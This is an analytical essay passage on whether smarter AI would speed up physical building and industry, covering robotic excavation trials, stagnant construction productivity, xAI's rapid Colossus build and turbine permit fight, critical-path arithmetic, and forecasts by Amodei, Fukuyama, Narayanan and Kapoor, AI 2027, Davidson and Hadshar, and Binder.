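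### Excavators, layout printers and bricklaying machines

Digging has attracted a lot of research because one machine does it with one arm. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) describes a full-scale test of an excavator whose control program had learned by trial and error. The excavator had to dig out boulders about 0.4 and 0.7 metres across, in soft and hard soil, and succeeded in 70% of 40 trials. A human operator with about 300 hours of experience succeeded in 83%. With the smaller boulders, both succeeded 90% of the time in soft soil, but in hard soil the machine's success rate fell to 50% and the operator's only to 80%.

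With only forty trials, the machine's true rate could be from about 55% to 82%, so the gap between it and the operator is uncertain. An operator with 300 hours of experience is also not a veteran. The way the machine failed is more informative than the gap. When loose soil piled up around a rock, the machine struggled to recover, while the operator noticed the change and approached from another side. The operator also remembered where a rock was after the bucket hid it.

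Moving loose soil is easier. *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) reports three runs of five scoops each, in which an excavator chose where to dig as the pile changed shape, without human intervention. That is far less digging than a week on site would involve. *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees* (2026) reports that other systems have worked for longer under practical conditions, but notes that improving one machine may not improve the whole job. If four lorries each need 25 minutes to drive away and return and 5 minutes to load, they carry 8 loads an hour. An excavator that loads twice as fast raises this only to 8.7, because it spends more time waiting for lorries.

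Other machines do one narrow part of a trade and leave the rest to people. Layout robots, such as Dusty Robotics' FieldPrinter, print the floor plan onto a finished slab after a crew has cleared the floor and set up reference points. Construction Robotics' SAM spreads mortar and places bricks while a mason tends the machine and finishes the joints. Canvas's machine coats and sands plasterboard after workers have hung it. All three need someone to prepare a fairly regular surface, which makes the site more like a factory line.

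A bricklaying machine's advertised speed can differ greatly from its daily output. Suppose a machine places 300 bricks an hour but spends half of an eight-hour day being moved, loaded and adjusted. It lays 1,200 bricks that day. If it needs two attendants, that is 600 bricks per worker, only a little more than a mason who lays 500. A useful independent report would therefore include every worker's hours, the downtime and the number of bricks that had to be relaid.

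### Has knowledge been the scarce input?

According to the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, output per construction worker was about the same in 2023 as in 1948, while output per worker in the whole economy more than tripled. Construction productivity has fallen since the 1970s, even though builders have had decades to benefit from better knowledge and computers have made drawing, calculation and scheduling far cheaper.

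Bad statistics could explain this strange result, since it is hard to separate higher building costs from better buildings. Goolsbee and Syverson (2023) checked for this in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* by using physical measures of housing construction, and found that productivity had stagnated or fallen there too. They also found that builders had become less efficient at turning materials into finished work.

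Goolsbee and Syverson's comparison of states bears most directly on knowledge. In many industries, more productive producers grow at the expense of the rest. But states with more productive construction sectors did not gain a larger share of US construction, and if anything they lost some. Goolsbee and Syverson suggest that market frictions may be blocking the shift of work toward more productive builders.

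Land-use rules are one possible explanation. If every project has to satisfy a different local authority and different neighbours, developers may build a few houses at a time instead of hundreds. Small projects suit small firms, and a firm that builds ten houses a year has little reason to buy an expensive machine or develop a standard design. If this is right, builders know about better methods but can't use them often enough to recover the cost.

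A shortage of knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but more intelligence could still help. Drawing software and spreadsheets couldn't inspect a site for incorrect steel or reorganise the day's work when a delivery failed. An AI system that did both cheaply would provide help that small firms have always had to ration. But it would still have to work within the same small projects and local rules, and the states' record gives little reason to expect good methods to spread quickly by themselves.

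### Colossus in 122 days

Some projects go up much faster than the averages suggest. The best-known recent example is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built in 2024. Charles Liang, who runs the server maker Super Micro, said it took his company and Musk only 122 days (Fortune, 2025). The building covers 750,000 square feet and held 100,000 NVIDIA AI chips. xAI says it doubled the number of chips in about 92 more days (Data Center Frontier, *xAI's AI Factories*).

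Musk had received quotes of 18 to 24 months, according to *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, an account by the data-centre supplier Introl. That would make xAI 4.5 to 6 times as fast as quoted. For comparison, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks from satellite images and permits.

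But xAI took over an existing factory, which the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020, so the foundations had already cured. Super Micro assembled the racks of servers in San Jose and shipped them ready to connect. Crews worked on the building, power, cooling and computers at the same time. Local officials had also spent months in private talks with xAI before the public announcement on 5 June 2024, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project.

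xAI also built a second project quickly, so the speed wasn't just luck. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Colossus 2 reached 200 MW in six months, compared with about 15 months for other builders' large sites.

### Turbines first, permits later

The Electrolux factory came with 15 MW of power. The local utility estimated that Colossus would need up to 150 MW (Fortune, 2024). It approved that amount but delivered it in stages, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

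| | Colossus 1, Memphis | Colossus 2's power plant, Southaven, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines arrive | Soon after June 2024 | Noise complaints by November 2025 |
| xAI applies for a permit | January 2025, for 15 turbines | 14 January 2026, for 41 turbines |
| Turbines before the permit | 35 on site in April 2025, more than 30 of them running | 27, according to the later lawsuit |
| Regulators grant the permit | 2 July 2025 | 10 March 2026 |
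| Challenge | Appeal dismissed as moot in December 2025 | Federal lawsuit filed in April 2026 |

Most of these dates come from SELC. The Memphis permit took longer than the reported construction of the data centre. The Mississippi permit took 55 days, and regulators issued it a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*).

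xAI argued that the turbines needed no permit unless they ran for a year, and regulators in both places accepted versions of this for temporary equipment. SELC replies that the US Environmental Protection Agency rejected the idea in January 2026, when it stated that portable turbines require permits too. The Justice Department sided with xAI in June and told the court that shutting off the power would threaten national security (Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) describes the filing). On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit and rejected xAI's claim that the machines count as "mobile sources", according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The case can now proceed.

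Meanwhile the plant kept growing. Gaffney writes in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that by July, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, and its capacity had reached about 1,775 MW. People living nearby describe a constant drone that keeps their children awake.

### What bought the speed

Gaffney quotes an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. The 27 turbines in the lawsuit can produce up to 495 MW (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). At the lower figure, computers using all of that power would earn $4.95 billion a year, or $13.6 million a day. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, which is at most 0.9% of a day's revenue (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*, 2026). Even if the court counted each turbine separately,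 the maximum would be $3.4 million a day, about a quarter of revenue.

Revenue isn't profit, and a company that trains its own models doesn't earn money from every megawatt. A court could also order the turbines shut down, which would cost far more than a fine. Still, given these sums, a company with enough money might accept the legal risk rather than wait for the grid.

Colossus therefore weakens the idea that construction times are fixed. Much of an ordinary schedule comes from doing jobs one after another, waiting for permission and refusing to pay for faster work, and determined managers can change all three. This gives some support to the substitution version of the single-axis claim, because finding an empty factory, designing repeatable racks and coordinating the crews are largely cognitive work, and an AI planner might have proposed the same plan.

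Other companies could have thought of the plan too, and none of its parts was secret. xAI also had the cash to order 100,000 chips, suppliers who gave it priority, officials who agreed in haste and an owner willing to run turbines before the permits arrived. A planner without that backing could write the plan but not carry it out. The example also transfers poorly to the battery factory, whose production lines need more adjustment than racks of servers and whose owner may earn much less from each day saved. The number of empty factories that already have a power line is also limited.

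## What happens to a whole project when only some tasks speed up

xAI built Colossus quickly partly by changing the order of the work. An AI planner might do the same for an ordinary factory, or it might leave the plan alone and only finish the desk work sooner. How much either helps depends on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, which sets its earliest finishing date.

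### Faster design on a fixed path

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the battery factory takes 8 months of design and paperwork, 12 months of permits and 16 months of building. Each stage has to wait for the one before it, so the project takes 36 months. If an AI system does the design and paperwork ten times faster, that stage takes 0.8 months and the project takes 28.8, making it 1.25 times as fast overall. If the system finishes that stage instantly, the project still takes 28 months, which is about 1.29 times as fast.

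The general formula is:

speed-up of the project = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. For the factory, *p* is 8 ÷ 36, or 22%. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), so a system a thousand times faster at design would shorten the project only slightly more than one ten times faster. Raising *p* helps far more. If the tenfold speed-up covered 60% of the schedule, the project would be 2.2 times as fast.

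### Changing the path

The calculation assumes that permits and building take as long as before. A capable planner might choose a site that already has most of its permits, or order prefabricated parts so crews have less to do on site. It might also run steps in parallel, direct workers more closely or seek a change in the law. Suppose the choice of site cuts the permit stage to 3 months and prefabricated parts cut building to 11 months.

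| Invented plan | Design | Permits | Building | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 12 | 16 | 36 | 1 |
| Design ten times faster | 0.8 | 12 | 16 | 28.8 | 1.25 |
| Faster design, permitted site | 0.8 | 3 | 16 | 19.8 | 1.82 |
| Faster design, prefabricated parts | 0.8 | 12 | 11 | 23.8 | 1.51 |
| Faster design and both changes | 0.8 | 3 | 11 | 14.8 | 2.43 |

The two changes save 14 months, nearly twice the 7.2 that faster design saves. They also make faster design more valuable. With human designers, the new plan would take 22 months, and designing ten times faster would speed up the project by a factor of 1.49 instead of 1.25.

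This supports the substitution version of the single-axis claim, because better planning makes up for slow permits and slow building, even without robots. But as with Colossus, the plan also depends on a suitable site being for sale and suppliers having spare capacity. Only options that human developers would have missed count as the AI planner's contribution.

Running steps in parallel can also lose money. Suppose the company orders $10 million of parts before its permit arrives, and there is a 30% chance that the authority demands a different layout and the parts become scrap. The expected loss is $3 million. If ordering early saves five months, it is worthwhile only if each month is worth more than $600,000 to the company.

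### Weak links in a whole economy

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If it is 0.5 and nobody moves between tasks, economists' standard formula for output becomes the formula above, with each task's share of costs in place of its share of time. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, the tasks that improve slowly, which economists call weak links, eventually hold back the rest.

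*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises growth models that differ on whether bottlenecks limit growth. In a model by Jones and Tonetti, slowly improving human labour limits growth. In another, growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation reaches new tasks fast enough. The spread of automation matters so much because, under the factory formula, raising the automated share of work from 90% to 99% raises the maximum gain from tenfold to a hundredfold.

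*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI's work as the final bottleneck. It argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, prevents a singularity, or growth without limit. That may be true, but a hundredfold increase in output would still transform the world, so finding a bottleneck doesn't settle whether growth will be dramatic.

Physical work could also hold back a project. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people remain necessary even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task would take infinite computing to automate. Most factory jobs seem unlikely to include such a task, since robots already do parts of many of them. When computing power is limited, a task that needs a large but finite amount of it can be enough to keep people in the job, which is a more realistic obstacle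 for the next few years.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return to labour is what one more worker adds if everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence, that is, how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. In the factory's fixed plan, doubling the speed of human designers saves 4 months. Doubling the speed of a system that is already ten times faster than they are saves 0.4 months, or about 12 days.

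Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic unpredictability, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. The battery factory has examples of each, such as concrete that needs time to cure and soil that nobody has sampled. Noahpinion expands on the data limit, arguing that intelligence extracts information from measurements, so more intelligence may add little once it has extracted all the information they contain.

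Amodei expects these limits to constrain progress most at first and less over time, as greater intelligence makes it possible to work around them, for instance by helping to create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy for clinical trials. His best evidence is from biology, where he thinks important discoveries could come at least ten times faster with more talented researchers. He notes that the same few people make many of these discoveries, and that it took about 25 years for anyone to turn a known bacterial defence into the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But factories mostly use known methods, and construction productivity has stagnated for decades despite better knowledge, so greater intelligence may help much less in manufacturing and construction.

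His imagined AI has no body and works through people and existing machines, so he doesn't need ability in mathematics to carry over to movement. But the AI must also be good at ordering materials and directing teams, and he assumes this by defining it as better at such remote work than the most capable people.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama grants for the sake of argument that machines will surpass people in some respects, but denies that a lack of intelligence is what holds back growth. His example is a poor city without clean water. Engineers already know what a good system looks like, but residents don't want higher bills, unionised workers fear for their jobs, shop owners object to dug-up streets, and armed gangs profit from reselling water.

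Fukuyama has to reject the substitution version of the single-axis claim, at least for politics and materials. He can accept that intelligence carries over fully to robots, since a city that refuses to have its streets dug up will also refuse to let skilled robots do it. He goes too far in saying that a superintelligent machine could not overcome the politics. By his own account, such a city lacks a plan for putting the system in place, and writing one is partly cognitive work. A good planner might guarantee the workers' jobs and lay the pipes street by street, although it would still need the finance minister's money.

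He also argues that no superintelligence could simulate real materials well enough to replace trial and error. But better simulation could save time without replacing it completely. If each prototype took a month and the designer needed three instead of ten, the project would be seven months shorter.

### Adoption at human speed

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In their 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. Developers first have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws may have to change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious.

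In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He compares AI with the electrification of factories, which required companies to reorganise. The usage figures will soon be out of date, but the gap between trying AI and reorganising a company around it may last longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the barriers outside the AI remaining when the AI improves, so it could hold even if AI became good at controlling robots. They say a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. Evidence against it would therefore have to come from deployment, such as a steep fall in the time between a robot's first reliable demonstration and its widespread use. Their argument is weaker for a new company, which has no old organisation to rebuild. The owner of the battery factory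 could plan the work around AI from the first day, although the permit office would still follow its old procedures.

### Waiving the rules and directing the workers

AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes what happens when governments remove many of these barriers. In its 2028, the United States and China are in an arms race and set up special economic zones with little red tape. A superintelligent AI called Agent-5 plans the factories and gives human workers detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the factories make a million robots a month, and the zones' economy could double in about a year on its own.

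The scenario shortens the critical path more than it speeds up individual steps. Existing factories switch to making robots, much as car plants switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. In the hypothetical battery factory, abolishing the permit stage and keeping the prefabricated parts would cut the total to 11.8 months, about a third of the original plan. Building would then take 93% of the schedule, so speeding up design further would hardly shorten the project.

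AI 2027 relies heavily on skill in one field transferring to others. Agent-5 specialises in AI research, but it can quickly teach itself to exceed top experts in fields outside its training. Reed rejects this step and doubts that automating AI research will rapidly produce superintelligence in every domain. The scenario doesn't need skilled robots at first, because people do the physical work. It doesn't need superhuman persuasion either. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

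But the two governments already want the factories, which makes that lobbying much easier. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states would have an advantage in such a race. One plausible reason is that they could overrule objectors.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, organisations three times as productive, and the manual workforce doubling as office jobs disappear. The two productivity figures come from gaps between average and top performers. Some of the gap between firms comes from better equipment, which advice through a headset can't provide, so they lower their estimate. Ten times the output would also need far more materials,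 and they admit they are guessing that resources won't be a bottleneck.

A large productivity gain also shortens a single project by less than it seems. Suppose that 4 of the factory's 16 months of building are spent waiting for curing, deliveries and trial runs, and that crews become six times as productive in the other 12. Building then takes 6 months. With faster design and the original permit times, the whole project takes 18.8 months, which is only 1.9 times as fast as before.

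In the next stage, robots build the factories that make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast this could go from the output of US manufacturing. For every $5.4 of buildings and machines, US manufacturing adds about $2.6 of value a year, so it would take about two years to reproduce its own capital. They expect better management by AI to shorten this to about one year. They call the work a rough research note and warn that some kinds of physical capital may improve too slowly to keep up.

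They expect physical tasks to come later because data on them is scarce and expensive, and they don't assume that ability in mathematics or code gives robots dexterity. The period of AI-directed labour requires only cognitive advances and millions of people who agree to have a machine monitor and instruct them. The robot stage requires robots at least as capable as human workers, whether their skill transfers from other domains or is learned from recordings of movement.

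### If an AI can do every remote job

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, states in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. He reasons that remote jobs as varied as mechanical engineering and animation require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so a system with all of these abilities would need only the machinery.

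The word "every" makes this more plausible, because steering a robot arm from another room is itself a remote job. But a system can have excellent scores in mathematics and code without meeting the condition. GPT-6 Astra has such scores, yet it almost always fails at precise insertion when it controls a robot directly. If developers reach Binder's threshold only by adding large amounts of robot data, his conclusion about growth could still hold, but cognitive ability alone wouldn't have produced that growth.

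Binder's growth estimate doesn't depend on how the robots became skilled. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) had objected to the idea of self-replicating robot factories on the grounds that nobody can ramp up one advanced product without ramping up all its components. Binder addresses this with government tables of what 402 US industries bought from one another in 2017. He finds that if robots replaced all human labour and the economy reinvested its output, production could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If half the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months.

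Binder disagrees with Fukuyama about materials, because mining is only about 1% of output and even large increases in its cost would slow growth little. Starting from today's economy would still take time, because few autonomous robots exist and he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time.

Binder answers the objection that people might still have to do one task in 20 by saying that freed workers could move to that task, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. The project formula also gives a factor of 20 when 95% of the work becomes instant. But workers can move only if they can learn the new task, and extra workers can't shorten a 30-day comment period. His answer therefore works better for a shortage of labour than for a wait on the critical path.

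Binder argues that if a country or state banned the robots, the factories would go elsewhere, and that "someone would say yes". His argument requires only one willing government with enough land and materials, but it is less useful for predicting when permission would come. The person who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on an online forum commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

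### Solar panels that repay their energy in ten days

Epoch AI argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters think hard about how good AI will become but rarely work out how hard a given technology is to build. It proposes that they define one technology concretely, state what the AI can do and which machines it controls, and then estimate the time or resources required. Forecasters don't have to decide whether general intelligence carries over to physical tasks, because they can make one estimate assuming AI that can do remote work and another assuming skilled robots. The only public example Epoch AI could think of was Binder's work on energy.

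In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder designs a solar power system that can be copied rapidly. Its panels last one year instead of 25, so they need far less protective material. Including storage and 1,000 km of transmission, each watt of average output takes 0.90 megajoules to build. A watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system generates the energy used to build it in 0.90 ÷ 0.0864 = 10.4 days. Other requirements lengthen the shortest possible doubling time.

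| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the solar system | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories and machines too | 13 days |
| Time to process materials and build the factories as well | 16 days |

Even with twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain, Binder's designs could double in about a month or less. This shows that slow energy production isn't a fixed physical limit on growth. But the design uses solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. It also assumes abundant robot labour, so it can't be evidence that robots will acquire the skill to do that work.

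Binder also calculates that if energy became free in an automated economy that otherwise used existing technology, the shortest doubling time would fall only from about 7 months to between 5 and 6. Machine tools and steel would then hold back growth. He thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips could constrain growth more than energy does, since their supply chains are longer, and says they are harder to analyse from first principles.

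A fuller version of what Epoch AI asks for would vary the robots as well as the panels. In one run, robots could install panels on flat ground while people make the electrical connections, to show how many electricians each doubling would need.
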